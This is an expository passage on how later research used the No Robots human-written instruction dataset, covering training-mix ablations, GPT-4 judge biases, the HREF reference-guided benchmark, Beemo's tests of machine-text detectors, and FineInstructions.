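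Tülu 3's developers tested the effect of some parts of the training data by removing them and training again. Without WildChat, a set of 100,000 real conversations with GPT-4, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score over 12 tests fell from 60.1 to 58.9. Removing the mathematics data lowered it to 58.2. They did not try removing No Robots, and the result would have been hard to interpret. If each No Robots example contributed as much as one from WildChat, removing all 9,500 would lower the average by about 0.1 points, while changing the random seed, the number that determines the order of the data, moved it by up to 0.3.

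The team also trained on smaller samples of the whole mix, and the average score kept rising up to the full 939,344 examples. H4's results had plateaued early, but the two experiments added different kinds of data. Larger samples of the Tülu 3 mix contained more worked mathematics, and scores on school-level maths problems rose sharply. H4 was adding more stories, emails and lists from No Robots, which the leaderboard tests don't reward. The TruthfulQA score, however, fell as the Tülu 3 sample grew.

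Anyone who trains on the Tülu 3 mix inherits No Robots with it. *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024) describes one such model, which went through the whole mix twice. Shin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *DynamixSFT*, changed the proportions during training, which could in principle have shown how much each dataset contributes. Every 50 steps, their program measures how far a single training step on each dataset reduces the model's loss on that dataset. It turns the results into a running score Q and draws the next examples from dataset k with probability

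$$p_k = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{e^{\beta Q_k}\,p_k^{(0)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta Q_j}\,p_j^{(0)}} + \frac{\gamma}{K}$$

Here p⁽⁰⁾ is a dataset's original share of the mix, β controls how strongly the scores count, K is the number of datasets, and γ sets how much of the sampling is divided equally among them.

Shin and colleagues set γ to 0.3 and mix 19 datasets, so each dataset is guaranteed a share of at least 0.3/19, or 1.6%, which is more than No Robots' original 1.0%. At the start, before anything has been measured, every Q is zero and No Robots' share is 0.7 × 1.0% + 1.6%, or about 2.3%, more than double its original share.

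An 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 61.6 with the original proportions and 63.1 with the adjusted ones. All 19 shares could change at once, so the gain can't be attributed to No Robots. Shin and colleagues say they did not analyse individual datasets, and they plot how the shares changed during training only for the older Tülu 2 mix, which doesn't include No Robots.

*Nile-Chat* (Shang, Abdine and colleagues, 2025) changed the data the most. The team built models for Egyptian Arabic, which people write in both Arabic and Latin letters, and combined the Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 mixes with other sources into 1.85 million instructions. No Robots supplied 9,500 of these before filtering, about half a percent. The team removed material that was unlikely to suit Egyptian users or translate well, and had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate the rest. A model trained on the result imitates Claude's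 Arabic rather than the annotators' English, so even a separate score for the No Robots portion would not measure the value of human writing.

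## Human answers as a yardstick for judges and detectors

H4's experience supported the warning in Hugging Face's dataset card that model judges favour models distilled from GPTs. The team had compared GPT-4's judgments of chatbots with those of human readers and found several differences.

### H4's experience with GPT-4 as a judge

Rajani described the comparison in the Stanford CS25 lecture. Scale AI supplied people who read pairs of chatbot answers and picked the better one, and H4 had GPT-4 do the same. The team turned each set of verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players by their results against each other.

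As a judge, GPT-4 favored models trained on data it had helped produce, which Rajani called "doping". She thought human writing was more factual and higher in quality, but "succinct and to the point". GPT-4 tended to favor long answers, varied vocabulary and lists, which put short, plain answers at a disadvantage.

Rajani did not say how large the preference was. It is a bias only if people don't share it, since a model trained on GPT-4's output may in fact be better. That is a good reason to collect human verdicts too, as the card advises.

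H4 also found that GPT-4 was biased towards the first answer. On a scale from 1 (the first answer is much better) to 8 (the second is much better), GPT-4 gave too many 1s, while people's ratings were spread fairly evenly. When H4 added a warning about this bias to the prompt, GPT-4 overcorrected and gave more 5s and 6s. The team reduced the problem by putting each model's answers first and second equally often. This doesn't correct for a preference for GPT-like style, because an answer's style is the same in either position.

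GPT-4's ratings agreed poorly with people's on mathematics, coding and reasoning, but well on brainstorming and creative writing. Rajani found this counterintuitive, since creative tasks have no single right answer. If the pattern holds, GPT-4 should be fairly reliable on most of the tasks in No Robots, because generation and brainstorming make up 57% of the data. The pattern would not explain why H4's own model lost to LIMA and OpenAssistant on MT-Bench.

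### HREF: showing the judge a human answer

A judge can also use a human answer as a reference when it compares two other answers. In December 2024, the Allen Institute for AI released *HREF*, a benchmark built on this idea (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The paper tested whether model judges agree with people more often when given a human answer to the same instruction.

They took instructions and human answers from No Robots for every task type except chat and coding, eight in all. Most came from the test split, and they added some training examples to categories that had too few. Experts wrote material for three more task types involving scientific text, which brought the total to 438 instructions.

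For each instruction, the team chose answers from four of 32 models and paired each with an answer from the largest Llama 3.1 model (405 billion parameters). This produced 1,752 pairs. Two of the four answers were longer than the large model's and two were shorter, so a judge could not do well just by favouring longer answers.

Four of the 16 annotators judged each pair, and they could declare a tie. The annotators were native English speakers with university degrees who had passed a screening test. They spent about three minutes on each judgment and never saw the human answers.

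To score a judge, Lyu and colleagues set aside one of the four human verdicts, took the most common verdict among the other three, and checked whether the judge agreed with it. They did this for each of the four verdicts and averaged the results. If three people chose answer A and one chose B, the most common remaining verdict is A no matter which one is set aside, so a judge that picks A scores 100% on that pair.

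| Judge | Agreement without the human answer | Agreement with it |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.8% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.2% | 67.9% |
| Smallest Llama 3.1 | 58.7% | 56.8% |

Random choice scores 48.2%. The human answer gave the three larger judges modest gains and hurt the smallest one, which Lyu and colleagues think was not capable enough to use it. With 1,752 pairs, the sampling error on a single rate is about one percentage point, although testing both versions of a judge on the same pairs removes some of that noise.

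The annotators scored 67.0% by the same method, slightly less than the best judge, but this doesn't mean Llama judges better than a person. When people split two against two, most of the three remaining verdicts always disagree with the one set aside, so the humans score zero on that pair, while a judge scores 50% whichever answer it picks.

For Llama 3.1 70B, the human answer helped most in closed QA, where a passage determines the right answer. Agreement there rose from 64.8% to 73.0%, but in brainstorming it fell from 65.3% to 62.5%, perhaps because one person's list of ideas is little help in judging a different list. The categories average about 160 pairs each, so these differences are rough estimates.

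Lyu and colleagues also found roughly the opposite of H4's pattern across tasks. The annotators agreed with each other less on brainstorming (62.6%) than on extraction (73.8%) or reasoning about numbers (74.3%), and the judges tended to follow the same pattern. Both findings can be right, because H4 compared ratings of whole models, while Lyu and colleagues counted verdicts on single pairs. People disagree about which of two poems is better, but much of that disagreement averages out over many poems.

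### Why the judges still preferred machine answers

Lyu and colleagues then had the same judges compare model answers directly with the human ones. Every judge strongly preferred the model answers, even though the human answers had made most of these judges more accurate.

The results are compatible because each test uses the human answer differently. In a direct comparison, the human answer is compared with a machine-written one, so a judge's preference for machine-like style always counts against it. When the human answer is only a reference, both candidates are machine-written, so much of that preference cancels out, and the judge can still use the human answer's content.

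One HREF instruction, for example, asks for a numbered list of the sizes ticks come in, based on a passage that compares them to a grain of sand, a poppy seed and an apple seed. A judge can use a plain human list of the three sizes to catch a candidate answer that leaves out the poppy seed, even if it would rate that list below a longer machine answer. The judge's prompt includes an instruction to check facts and any requested length or format against the human answer.

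References written by GPT-4 Turbo helped all four judges less than the human ones did. This suggests that the human answers contain information that a strong model's answer lacks, at least for judging other models' answers.

This does not show that the human answers are better. Lyu and colleagues suspect that the judges respond to style and overlook correctness, but a strong model in 2024 may also have written better answers than a paid annotator did in 2023. Human readers could have settled the question by comparing human and model answers, but the annotators judged only model answers.

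### The finished benchmark and its limits

For the finished benchmark, experts wrote 4,258 new instructions and answers, which the institute keeps private so that developers can't train on them. Developers can test their models on a public development set of 430 items from the No Robots test split. Models rank almost identically on the two sets, with a correlation of 0.98.

HREF scores some tasks without a model judge. For open QA, it represents each answer as a list of numbers and picks the candidate closer to the human answer. This method agreed with the annotators on 60.5% of pairs, more often than any of the model judges. Always picking the shorter answer would have agreed on 61.6%, so the annotators seem to have preferred shorter answers to factual questions.

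A model can therefore do well on these questions by resembling the annotators. On the development set, an early open chatbot called gpt4all-13b-snoozy wins 77.6% of its open QA comparisons, about the same as GPT-4 Turbo's 74.1%. Across all tasks, it wins 14.0%, while GPT-4 Turbo wins 56.0%. The two models are unlikely to be equally good at answering questions, and similarity to a short human answer probably inflates the weaker model's score.

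### Do the references have to be human?

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, used HREF as one of five test sets for judges that are given a reference. They thought earlier prompts gave judges too little guidance on how to use the reference. Their prompt instructs the judge to check facts against the reference and to discourage material that goes beyond it.

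On HREF, 11 open models acting as judges averaged 77.3% accuracy with the benchmark's original prompt without a reference, 79.2% with its prompt that includes a reference, and 82.7% with the new prompt. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the answer people preferred, so these figures are not comparable with the agreement rates above.

Small judges also improved when given a reference. Across the five test sets, Llama 3.1 8B scored 71.8% with the team's best reference-free prompt and 79.4% with a reference. The small judge's decline in the HREF experiment may therefore have been due more to the prompt than to the model's ability.

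GPT-4o wrote the references for this experiment, so judges can benefit from a reference that no person wrote. But a model's answers are less likely to help a judge that is as capable as the model. In a smaller test, Shi and colleagues gave human-edited references to the strongest judges, and all of them improved. Human references are probably most useful for judges this strong.

Shi and colleagues also used references in training. They had a Llama 3 8B model judge its own answers, then trained it on those judgments with DPO. The model scored 73.1% on AlpacaEval with references and 67.5% without them. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, wrote about 60,000 references for around $40, while H4 may have paid up to $50 for each demonstration in No Robots. Human references would have to be much better to justify the extra cost in a training set of this size.

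### Beemo and the length of human answers

*Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024) uses No Robots to test detectors, programs that try to tell machine-written text from human writing. It takes 2,187 prompts and their human answers from five categories of the dataset, and adds an answer to each prompt from one of ten open models, including H4's Zephyr.

A team of 25 experienced editors then corrected the machine answers, checking facts where necessary and improving the style. The team discarded answers that needed no editing or were too poor to repair. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B also each edited every machine answer, using three editing prompts. Each No Robots prompt has nine texts: one human answer, one machine answer, one edited by an expert and six edited by models.

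The average lengths, in tokens, show how brief the human answers are:

| Category | Human answer | Machine answer | Machine answer after expert editing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Closed QA | 27 | 83 | 61 |
| Open QA | 89 | 186 | 128 |
| Summarize | 74 | 143 | 98 |
| Generation | 226 | 306 | 278 |
| Rewrite | 241 | 250 | 243 |

The machine answers are about three times as long as the human ones in closed QA and about twice as long in open QA and summaries. Rewrites are nearly equal in length, probably because the original text largely determines how long they should be.

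The human answers may be shorter because they are concise or because they are incomplete. The editors removed about 60% of the machine answers' extra length in open QA and about 65% in summaries. In a survey, they complained that machine answers were repetitive and over-explained. Much of the extra length therefore seems to have been padding. But the edited answers were still longer than the human ones, so some of the extra material may have been worth keeping.

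These counts are further evidence that Rajani's average of 211 tokens refers to answers, not prompts. The human answers in these five categories average about 187 tokens and the prompts about 82, weighted by category size in No Robots.

### What the detectors missed

Artemova and colleagues tested 33 detector configurations, some of which used the same method with different language models. Many of the methods measure how predictable a text is to a language model, since machine-written text tends to be more predictable. The score is the probability that a detector rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, so guessing gives 50%.

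Detectors often failed to recognise machine answers that experts had edited, while editing by another model disguised them much less. Binoculars, one of the better detectors, scored 84% on unedited machine answers, 61% after expert editing and 78–80% after editing by a model. The experts changed about 70% of the text on average, although the guidelines recommended 20% to 40%. Correcting only a few sentences may not disguise an answer as well.

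Beemo depends on the No Robots answers being human-written, which H4 had asked the vendor to ensure. The detector scores are a weak check on this. The best configuration scored 88% at separating the human answers from unedited machine answers, which would be very unlikely if most of the "human" answers had come from a chatbot. But the score can't rule out a small amount of cheating, because if 5% of the "human" answers were machine-written and looked like the other machine texts, it would fall by only about two percentage points.

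More recent work measures how much of a text AI has edited. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to estimate, for each word, whether AI has edited it and how large the change was. The overall score is the share of edited words multiplied by the average size of the edits. A text scores 0.1 if 40% of its words have light edits with an average size of 0.25, or if 10% of its words are completely changed.

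Bao and colleagues used Beemo as one of their test sets. Their score fell when people edited AI text and rose when AI edited it further. This pattern agrees with the original detector results, and the score gives more detail than a label of human or machine.

### Prompts without the human answers

In *FineInstructions* (2026), Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch used only the prompts from No Robots. They wanted enough instruction data to train a model from scratch, and they counted No Robots among the datasets too small for that. The 9,490 prompts they took made up roughly 0.04% of their collection of about 21.5 million queries from 20 sources.

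A small model turned each query into a reusable template by replacing its specific details with labelled blanks. Another program matched the templates with web documents, and a model filled in the blanks and answered mostly with passages copied from the document. This produced more than a billion pairs of instructions and answers. The process did not use the answers that H4 had paid the No Robots annotators to write.

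A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs scored 33.0% on MixEval, which draws its questions from existing benchmarks, while a model trained on the same amount of text from the original documents scored 24.0%. No Robots was far too small a part of the collection to account for much of that gain. Patel and colleagues describe their templates as coming from real users' queries, which is not quite true of No Robots, whose annotators wrote prompts to fill H4's quotas.
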